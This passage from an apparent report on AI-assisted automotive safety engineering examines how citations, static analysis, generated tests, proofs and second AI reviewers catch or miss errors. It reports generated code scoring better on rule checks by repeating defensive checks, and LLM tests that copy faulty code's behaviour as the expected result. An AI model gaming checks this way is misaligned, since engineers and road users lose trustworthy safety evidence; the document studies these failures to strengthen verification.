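The regulation exists. Suppose the team has also confirmed the edition. The row for 42 km/h is in the table and contains the number 10, so the citation passes the first three steps. It fails the fourth because 10 km/h is the impact speed limit for a laden car, while an unladen car must not hit the stationary car. An unladen car that hit it at 8 km/h would meet the generated requirement but break the regulation.

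Searching for mismatched numbers wouldn't catch the error, because "42", "10" and "unladen" all appear in the table. A reviewer could also miss it if the screen showed the row, "42, 10.00, 0.00", without the column headings.

Suppose the engineer changes "unladen" to "laden". The passage then supports the requirement, but the citation would fail the fifth step if the product were a van outside category M1. It would fail the sixth if the customer's specification allowed no impact at this speed with any load, because the requirement would be wrong for the project even though it was correct under the regulation.

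### What a passed check covers

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research results, explains why a passed check can mislead. It distinguishes the author's claim, the artefact that a tool examines, and the verdict. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it cannot establish that the artefact expresses the claim.

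In one of their examples, the claim is that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.368, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their system refuted the first reading and proved the second, but only the claim's author can choose between them.

For a citation, the claim is the generated requirement and the artefact may be only the quoted text. A verdict of "quotation found" is then correct but does not show whether the quotation supports the requirement. A busy reviewer may read a green tick as covering all six steps, so it would be better to display what the software checked, such as "quotation found in the 2018 edition; support not checked".

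An LLM can attempt the fourth step, and two practices from the framework would make its verdict more informative. One is to freeze the claim before any check, so the tool can't replace it with a weaker one that the source supports. The other is to change one detail and run the check again. In the braking example, a sound checker should reject the requirement for an unladen car and accept it for a laden one. If it gives the same verdict both times, it isn't using the load condition.

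Eigner and colleagues argue that agreement between AI systems is not evidence that either has interpreted a claim correctly, because both may misread it in the same way. Their framework leaves questions of interpretation to a person at four fixed points. They have not yet measured how many errors the framework finds or how much time it takes, and they ran only the tool checks on their example, not the full audit.

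### How accurate are generated citations?

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates citations in research reports generated by 14 LLMs. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy. So the errors are concentrated at the fourth step, where software is least able to find them.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research agent built on a much smaller model, one that can run on a personal device. The cited sources supported at most about 58% of the agent's cited claims, according to automated scoring. In that configuration, the agent found only about 40% of the papers that human authors had cited on the same subject. Larger models probably do better, but one score isn't enough, because an assistant can represent its sources accurately and still cite the wrong ones.

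The closest test on standards had LLMs review the documents themselves. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards. Some were wrong or missing references to other standards, and others changed the strength of an obligation, for example between "shall" and "should". Human reviewers found 83% of the errors. The best of 14 LLMs working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 52%. A system of specialised agents raised the best result to 73%.

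These models are recent, so the test is fair evidence against leaving the last three steps to an LLM. But the evidence is indirect because the models had to search whole documents for errors, whereas a citation directs them to one passage. The human reviewers, two experts and three trained graduate students, also missed about one planted error in six.

None of these studies measured how often an assistant cites the right clause of a safety standard for a requirement it generated. A team can estimate this for its own documents. If 60 randomly chosen citations all pass the six steps, the team can claim an error rate of at most about 5%, by the same rule of thumb as before.

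### Do readers open citations?

Citations also affect people who never read them. Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random removed 0.27 of that. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the remaining 0.12 points could well be chance. Each citation appeared as a plain number, so random and relevant ones looked the same unless participants moved the mouse over the number to see the web address. They did this for 193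 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), so most of the 0.27-point drop can't have come from people noticing an irrelevant address. The drop may be a chance difference between the groups.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a much larger collection of more than 12,000 votes, in which people chose between two answers from AI systems that search the web. For about 800 conversations, an LLM judged whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant or contradicted it. One more standardised unit of supporting citations was associated with about 1.34 times the odds of winning the vote (coefficient 0.29), compared with 1.31 times for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Answers with many citations may also be better in other respects, so these figures do not prove that the citations caused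 people to prefer those answers.

Members of the public rarely open citations. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), 1% of visits to a results page with an AI-generated summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources. Shi, Gu and Zhu found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) that people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

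An engineer who has to sign a hazard analysis should check citations far more often than someone looking up a recipe. But in the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 statements were wrong. If the team left checking to the reviewer's curiosity, and the reviewer opened one citation in ten at random, they would see the sources for about five of the wrong statements. The other 45 would look better supported than if they had no citation. Reviewers don't choose at random, and participants in Ding's experiment checked more often when they trusted the answer less. That helps if the wrong statements look suspicious, but the braking requirement above doesn't look suspicious.

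If the tool displayed the cited passage beside the statement, reviewers could check it without opening the source. It is uncertain whether they would then catch more errors, since the plain-English comments in the assertion experiment did not help significantly. A team can test this by including, among its planted errors, statements whose citations are real but do not support them.

### What to require of the tool

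**Every statement needs its own citation.** *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical summaries from Google that averaged 283 words and, when they cited anything, 8.5 sources. If a tool listed that many sources at the end of a page, the reviewer would have to work out which source supported which sentence. A requirement that sets a time limit and demands a driver warning makes two claims, so it needs two citations or should be split in two. If the tool derives a figure from two documents, it should cite both and show the calculation.

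The citation also has to give an exact location. "ISO 26262" alone passes the first step but doesn't show the reviewer where to look. A citation to text should give the clause number and the quoted words, and a citation to code should give the file, line and version. A citation to a table should include the row and column headings. In the invented example, the tool would have had to cite "42 km/h, stationary, laden" for a requirement about an unladen car, and the reviewer could have seen the mismatch without opening the regulation. Zolfaghari and colleagues' system keeps the regulation's paragraph numbers attached to its text, so citations this precise are possible, at least for numbered documents.

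The version belongs in the citation too, so that the team can tell which statements to recheck when the source changes.

Finally, the tool needs a way to report "no source found". Of the 3,481 medical summaries, 327 cited nothing, and these tended to answer longer questions. A missing citation could mean that the tool searched and found nothing or that it never searched. An explicit message shows the reviewer where to spend time, and the engineer can then supply a source, record the statement as an assumption that someone must confirm, or delete it. *ResearchQA* includes questions that the paper in hand does not answer, for which the right response is to decline, and a team could test its own assistant in the same way. The team also has to accept the message. If managers insist on a source for every line, the tool's developers will probably tune it to cite something, and a loosely related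 clause is harder to deal with than a reported gap.

The six steps do not reveal a missing hazard. In the earlier parking brake example, the citations for all 40 listed hazards could pass every step even though one hazard was omitted, because the omitted hazard has no statement to cite.

Running the check in reverse helps a little. Software can list the clauses, requirements and components that no statement cites. *ArgRE* does something similar for standards by calculating the share of applicable clauses that an LLM classifies as satisfied by at least one accepted requirement. Such a list could expose a forgotten clause, or a sensor that the analysis never mentions. It can't expose a hazard that none of the documents describes, and ISO 26262 doesn't list the hazards of a particular car.

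A strict citation rule could even make omissions more likely. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes an assistant that suggests potential hazards, though its developers consider the technology not yet reliable enough to work alone. The most valuable suggestions would be hazards nobody has written down before, which would all come back as "no source found". When a newly proposed hazard has no source, the team should investigate it and use only their findings to decide whether it stays in the analysis.

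## Which later checks catch what the reviewer misses?

In the earlier example, the reviewer misses 15 of the 50 errors in a draft hazard analysis. Engineers then use the analysis to write safety requirements, code and tests, and later checks may reveal some of the 15. How many depends on the conditional detection rate, the share of the errors missed by the reviewer that the later checks find:

errors left = errors before review × (1 − reviewer's detection rate) × (1 − conditional detection rate)

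If the later checks find 80% of the 15 errors the reviewer misses, 3 remain (50 × 0.3 × 0.2). If they tend to miss the same kinds of errors as the reviewer and find only 40%, 9 remain.

A check's overall detection rate is a poor substitute for its conditional rate, the share of the reviewer's missed errors that it finds. Suppose a later check would find 40 of the original 50 errors, or 80%. If 34 of those 40 are among the 35 the reviewer has already caught, the check finds only 6 of the 15 the reviewer missed, or 40%. That leaves 9 errors, where a team using the overall rate would expect 3.

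### Why separate checks miss the same errors

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) show in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining checks depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them. Their model builds on research into software diversity, where separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. That research found that even independently developed programs can't reasonably be expected to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

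The same applies to finding errors. Suppose a check misses easy errors 10% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and there are equal numbers of each. It misses 30% on average. Two such checks, working without any contact, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That averages 13%, although multiplying the two averages would give 9%. In general, if *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the chances that each check misses a given error,

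share missed by both = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when the same errors are hard for both checks, and here it is 0.04. If the second check instead missed 10% of the errors that are hard for the first and 50% of those that are easy for it, the covariance would be −0.04 and only 5% of errors would get past both. A mediocre check whose strengths differ from the reviewer's can therefore be more useful than a good check with similar strengths.

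A team can estimate the conditional rate by planting errors and running only the ones the reviewer misses through the later checks. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the later checks catch 12 of 15 missed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to 96%.

### Errors that pass every check derived from them

| Check | What it can find | What it normally misses |
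|---|---|---|
| **Static analysis** | Code that breaks a rule or could, for example, read outside an array | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing |
| **Testing** | Behaviour that differs from the expected result | A wrong expected result, or a condition nobody tested |
| **Proof** | Any departure from the formal requirement | A formal requirement that doesn't express the real need |
| **Independent assessment** | Wrong requirements, weak arguments and missing hazards | Anything the assessor doesn't read or doesn't know about |
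| **Second AI reviewer** | Contradictions, unsupported statements and some missing hazards | Mistakes that similar models share |

The invented requirement let an unladen car hit a stationary one at up to 10 km/h, although the regulation allows no impact. Suppose the reviewer approves it and a programmer implements it perfectly. The static analyser reports no errors. A test from 42 km/h ends in an impact at 8 km/h and passes. A proof then shows that the impact speed never exceeds 10 km/h. All three results are correct, but the car breaks the regulation because each check used the wrong requirement as its standard. A test engineer who took the expected result from the regulation's table would have found the error on the first run.

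A missing hazard is harder to find because it leaves nothing to test. If the analysis never mentions that the parking brake could release on a slope, the team writes no requirement, code or test for it. The project can still report tests for all of its requirements. A road trial might expose the problem, but only if somebody happened to park on a slope in the right conditions.

The 15 errors in the example aren't equally likely to be caught later. A test that cuts the main power supply will expose a false statement that the backup sensor has its own. A false QM rating is worse, because it exempts the hazard from some of the checks that might have exposed the error.

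### Static analysis and the AUMOVIO study

Static analysis suits the sort of slip that a tired reader overlooks, and it finds the thousandth one as reliably as the first. Its score can still be misleading, as Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, discovered when they built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a German car parts supplier. They compared generated code with the company's production code on 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in the related language C++. Simple programs searched each function for patterns that broke rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for car software. These are the average violations per function for two of the five model set-ups and for the engineers:

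| | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 32B** | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| **Engineers** | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

On C, the engineers' code, which already runs in production vehicles, looks worse than every model's code. Zinovyeva and colleagues read the output and saw a likely reason. The generated functions were full of defensive code, such as a check that a pointer (the memory address of some data) isn't empty before using it. Engineers often leave this check out because the code that calls the function has already made it. The pattern search looks at one function at a time, so it counts the omission as a violation.

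The models could therefore raise their scores by repeating checks everywhere, without making the code safer. The extra branches also use memory and complicate timing analysis, both of which matter in a car's small computers. The study doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from repeated checks. The models had another advantage because their instructions included the rules used for scoring. The engineers outscored the models on the C++ coding rules, which depend more on the company's own conventions.

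None of this establishes whose code is safer, because the study includes no functional tests and didn't check whether the generated code compiled. The pattern search was also much cruder than a commercial analyser, which can follow data from one function to another. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend the search only as a quick filter before the proper tools. The nine AUMOVIO developers who tried the assistant for two weeks seem to have been suitably wary. Only one said its code always followed the rules, while five said it did most of the time.

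Developers can run the assistant's rule check themselves on any code, including their own, so the check doesn't depend on the AI alone to start it. Zinovyeva and colleagues also advise against using the same family of models to generate and check code, since the generating and checking models could miss the same defect.

### Tests generated from the same output

A test needs an input and an oracle, which defines the correct result. An LLM that generates tests from existing code may take the oracle from what the code already does. If the code is faulty, such a test still passes and adds to coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, so the project's two most visible measures of testing improve while the fault remains. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which basing the tests on faulty code cut the share of faults they detected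 from 25% to about 14%.

Better instructions have a limited effect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave test suites inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults in LLM-generated code. The study had removed trivial faults, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary code.

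Hiding the code from the test writer is more promising. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five LLMs generate test oracles for ten real bugs using only a plain-language requirement. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the code under test. Ten bugs is a very small sample, and the results varied considerably across bugs and models. The approach also protects only against errors in the code, because an oracle generated from a wrong requirement will be wrong in the same way.

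A team's reasoning is circular if it relaxes its review because tests will follow. The team classifies the tool as TD1 partly because it expects later tests to catch errors, much as NVIDIA's engineers counted on "downstream activities" for their requirements tool. But whoever plans those tests assumes the requirements are correct because somebody has reviewed them. If an AI generated both the requirements and the tests, nobody may have compared either with an outside source.

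If a manager halves the review time for the 1,000 statements, the search model used earlier predicts that the detection rate falls from 70% to 45%, which leaves about 27 errors instead of 15. The tests would have to find about 45% of those 27 errors to get back to 15. If they find 40%, about 16 errors remain, more than the full review would have left with no tests at all.

That may slightly underestimate the tests, because a longer review would have caught the 12 extra errors, and they may be easier for tests to catch too. But this doesn't hold if the assistant generates the tests from the same draft, since the tests will then treat the draft's errors, easy or hard, as correct answers. At least some expected results therefore have to come from another source, such as the regulation, the customer's specification, measurements on an earlier vehicle or an engineer's own calculation.

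### What a proof can settle

A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for a large program. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse when a proof succeeds. A checker is sound if it accepts only work that meets the formal requirement, the version precise enough for a computer to evaluate. The formal requirement is faithful if it expresses what the engineers need. Mathematicians can sometimes prove soundness, but when the need is stated in ordinary language, faithfulness generally can't be proved and depends on engineering judgement. The proof in the braking example could come from a sound checker, because the fault was in the formal requirement.

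Tan's framework, published in October 2026, divides a project into units of work and assigns each to one of five regimes:

| Regime | Role of the AI | What decides whether to use the result | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Generates the work | A fixed program that checks it | Accepted work meets the formal requirement, if the checker is sound |
| **B** | Generates the work | A score with a threshold set on sample cases | A limit on the error rate for similar tasks and the same model version |
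| **C** | Drafts the work, or only gives advice | An authorised person | A named person accepted or produced the result |
| **D** | None | An established engineering tool | The established tool produced the result |
| **E** | None | People working without AI | No AI output contributed |

An AI-drafted hazard analysis reviewed by an engineer belongs in regime C. The guarantee in that regime covers only who accepted the work, not whether it is correct, so it can't support a TD1 rating by itself.

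Regime B needs many similar tasks, so it can't be used for most one-off design decisions. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted results with no errors among them, by the calculation used earlier for planted errors.

For regime A, Tan derives how much a checked AI process improves on the process it replaces:

improvement = a × (q − g)

Here *a* is the share of the AI's work that the checker accepts, *q* is how often the old process would have been wrong on those tasks, and *g* is how often accepted work meets the formal requirement but not the real one. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the work and the old process would have been wrong on 4% of those tasks. If *g* is 1%, the share of correct results rises by 2.7 percentage points. If *g* is 6%, the share falls by 1.8 points, even though the checker never makes a mistake. The formula assumes that the task recurs and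 that rejected work goes to a process as good as the old one.

Dividing the work between a checker and a reviewer creates another risk. If a team tells its reviewers to look only at what the checker doesn't cover, anything missing from both the checker's rules and the reviewers' instructions will go unchecked.

Tan tried the framework on a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Of the analysis's 17 units of work, one was in regime A, ten were in C and six were in D. Claude Opus 5.5 generated a program that draws the spar's three-dimensional shape, and the shape passed all 23 fixed checks on the first attempt. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered shapes, and it gave the expected result each time. But the 23 checks covered only the shape, so passing them didn't show whether the spar was strong enough.

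Conventional software then calculated the stresses by dividing the spar into thousands of small elements. Engineers repeat the calculation with smaller elements and trust the answer only if it converges, meaning it stops changing much. Tan had set the permitted change at 5% in advance. In the flange, the strip along the spar's edge, the highest stress counted under the rule rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the second figure.

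The limit was 469 megapascals, so the spar appeared to have plenty of margin. But the rule required a converged value, so the evaluation program passed none of the four stress criteria and left them to engineering judgement. The two buckling criteria passed because their figures had converged and were well above the threshold.

The high stress was at the tip, where the load entered the spar. Tan's rule had allowed for a peak like this at the clamped end but not at the tip, so the approved rule was not fully faithful. A later calculation that left out both ends of the flange changed by only about 0.2%. Tan recorded the gap and left the rule and the verdicts unchanged, rather than excluding the tip and declaring a pass.

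This is a single run by one researcher, who both approved the criteria and judged the unresolved results. An independent engineer might have questioned the stress rule before the run. One successful program is also very little evidence of how often Claude would produce an acceptable shape.

### Independent assessment

An independent assessor can ask whether the requirements are right, so assessment is one of the few later checks that can find a wrong requirement or a missing hazard. According to *LLMs as Judges*, a safety case usually gets one review from the organisation that wrote it and another from the certification authority.

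The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers, and the authors may not realise how much background they have left out. Reviewers with hundreds of pages to read may comment on the presentation instead of the argument. This is a particular problem with AI-generated documents, which tend to be well presented whether or not they are correct.

Assessors may also read only a sample. An assessor who reads a tenth of the 1,000 statements and recognises every error there can expect to find one or two of the 15. Even one serious error should make them ask how the review missed it, and the answer may be more useful than the correction.

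Experts don't always agree on what counts as a problem, either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of defeaters that an LLM had generated for two safety cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control and the other the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

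κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. When rating the reasons behind the cruise control defeaters, the experts agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, while chance would have produced about 57%. Kappa is often low when both people give most items the same rating, as they did here, so it may understate how closely the experts agreed. Even so, one expert's acceptance is weak evidence that another would agree.

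Disagreement can help a team find errors, since two assessors who notice different things will find more between them than either would alone. The team gets this benefit only if it investigates every concern, including those that just one assessor raises.

### A second AI reviewer

A second LLM can reread the whole draft in minutes without tiring, but it may not catch anything that the first model and the human reviewer both missed. The first model generated each of the 15 remaining errors as if it were true, and a similar model may well accept them.

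*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

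Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong a share *p* of the time, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

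chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, this is about 0.6, so a second judge that is right 92% of the time overall would correct only about 40% of the first one's mistakes. At that rate, the 15 errors would fall to 9. The agreement with the invented figure is a coincidence, because choosing between two answers is different from reviewing a hazard analysis. But the calculation shows how an accurate reviewer can catch far fewer of another's mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

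Adding more judges helps less than their number implies. Hossain and colleagues convert a group of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of instruction each, is equivalent to about 3.5. When several models vote on possible defects, as NVIDIA proposes, a unanimous vote may therefore provide little more evidence than a single opinion. Mixing strong and weak models increased the effective number of independent judges, but on one of the two tests the three leading models still gave more accurate majority verdicts than the mixed group. Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and another type of AI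 judge tended to make mistakes on the same items.

An AI reviewer's mistakes can also depend on those of a conventional tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked LLMs to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a static analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a necessary check, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. True notes hardly helped.

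A team that passes "no problem found" from an analyser to an LLM and then to an engineer may therefore count three checks but really have only one. Asking the LLM to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When the notes contained false assurances, having the LLM verify each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance. The experiment used fabricated assurances, so it doesn't show how often a real analyser would mislead an LLM.

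*LLMs as Judges* tests the most relevant task, reviewing whole safety cases. Four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave reasonably good reviews when prompted with formal review criteria. But some comments were too generic to be useful and others were hallucinated, so the paper concludes that people still have to refine the reviews. These models are now fairly old. The three main scores rated how coherent, useful and informative the comments were, so they don't measure what share of errors the models would catch.

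Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to reproduce the ratings on which their two experts agreed, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. Using the program makes the ratings more consistent, but it will also learn any mistakes that the experts share.

A second AI reviewer is still useful. Reducing 15 errors to 9 is worth a few minutes of computing, as long as nobody shortens the human review in exchange. The reviewer's independence probably depends on its inputs as well as on the choice of model. An LLM that reads the design documents and compiles its own list of hazards has at least some chance of noticing an omission, while one that reads only the finished draft is as poorly placed to notice it as the human reviewer who skimmed that draft.

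### Can conventional checks replace most of the review?

Slotosch (2025) makes the most ambitious case for later checks in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*. In his proposed toolchain, AI designs the software architecture, writes the code and tests, and carries out reviews. The team classifies every AI tool under ISO 26262 and checks the tools' output with conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage. Slotosch concludes that only a minimal number of human interventions would remain. In a separate talk, *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design*, he argues that the existing ISO 26262 rules for tools are enough to assess such AI tools.

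Part of the case for conventional analysers is strong. Such a tool doesn't learn from the same text as the LLM, and a fluent explanation doesn't affect its results, so its errors should have little in common with those of the model or the human reader. It also applies the same rule to every line, however large the output. A good analyser is therefore a better safeguard against out-of-bounds array reads in AI-generated code than an engineer reviewing their 900th function of the week.

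If the wrong braking requirement enters the toolchain, every conventional measure can work as intended and the error still reaches the car. One AI designs an architecture for the requirement, another writes the code, and a third writes a test that permits an impact at 10 km/h. The analyser finds no faults. Coverage reaches 100%, but it measures only which code the tests ran, not whether the expected results were right. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the requirement will also approve the code.

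The classifications could also become circular. A team might rate the code generator TD1 because tests will catch its errors, and the test generator TD1 because a review of the tests will catch its errors. If an AI also does that review, the team has to extend the argument until it reaches a person or a check that doesn't depend on the same requirement.

Slotosch's proposal is more convincing within its stated scope, Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development and takes its safety requirements from earlier stages. If engineers have checked those requirements thoroughly against outside sources, it may be reasonable to leave much of the code checking to tools. He also suggests extending the toolchain to other stages of development, which would be much harder to justify for hazard analysis because there is no code for static analysis or coverage measurement.

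Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical and acknowledges the lack of practical experience with it. A useful trial would plant errors in both the code and the requirements, run the whole toolchain, and count the undetected errors of each kind separately, because a combined figure could hide the difference. If the checks found 95 of 100 coding errors but only 1 of 10 wrong requirements, the overall detection rate would be 87%, and nine of the 14 remaining errors would be wrong requirements.
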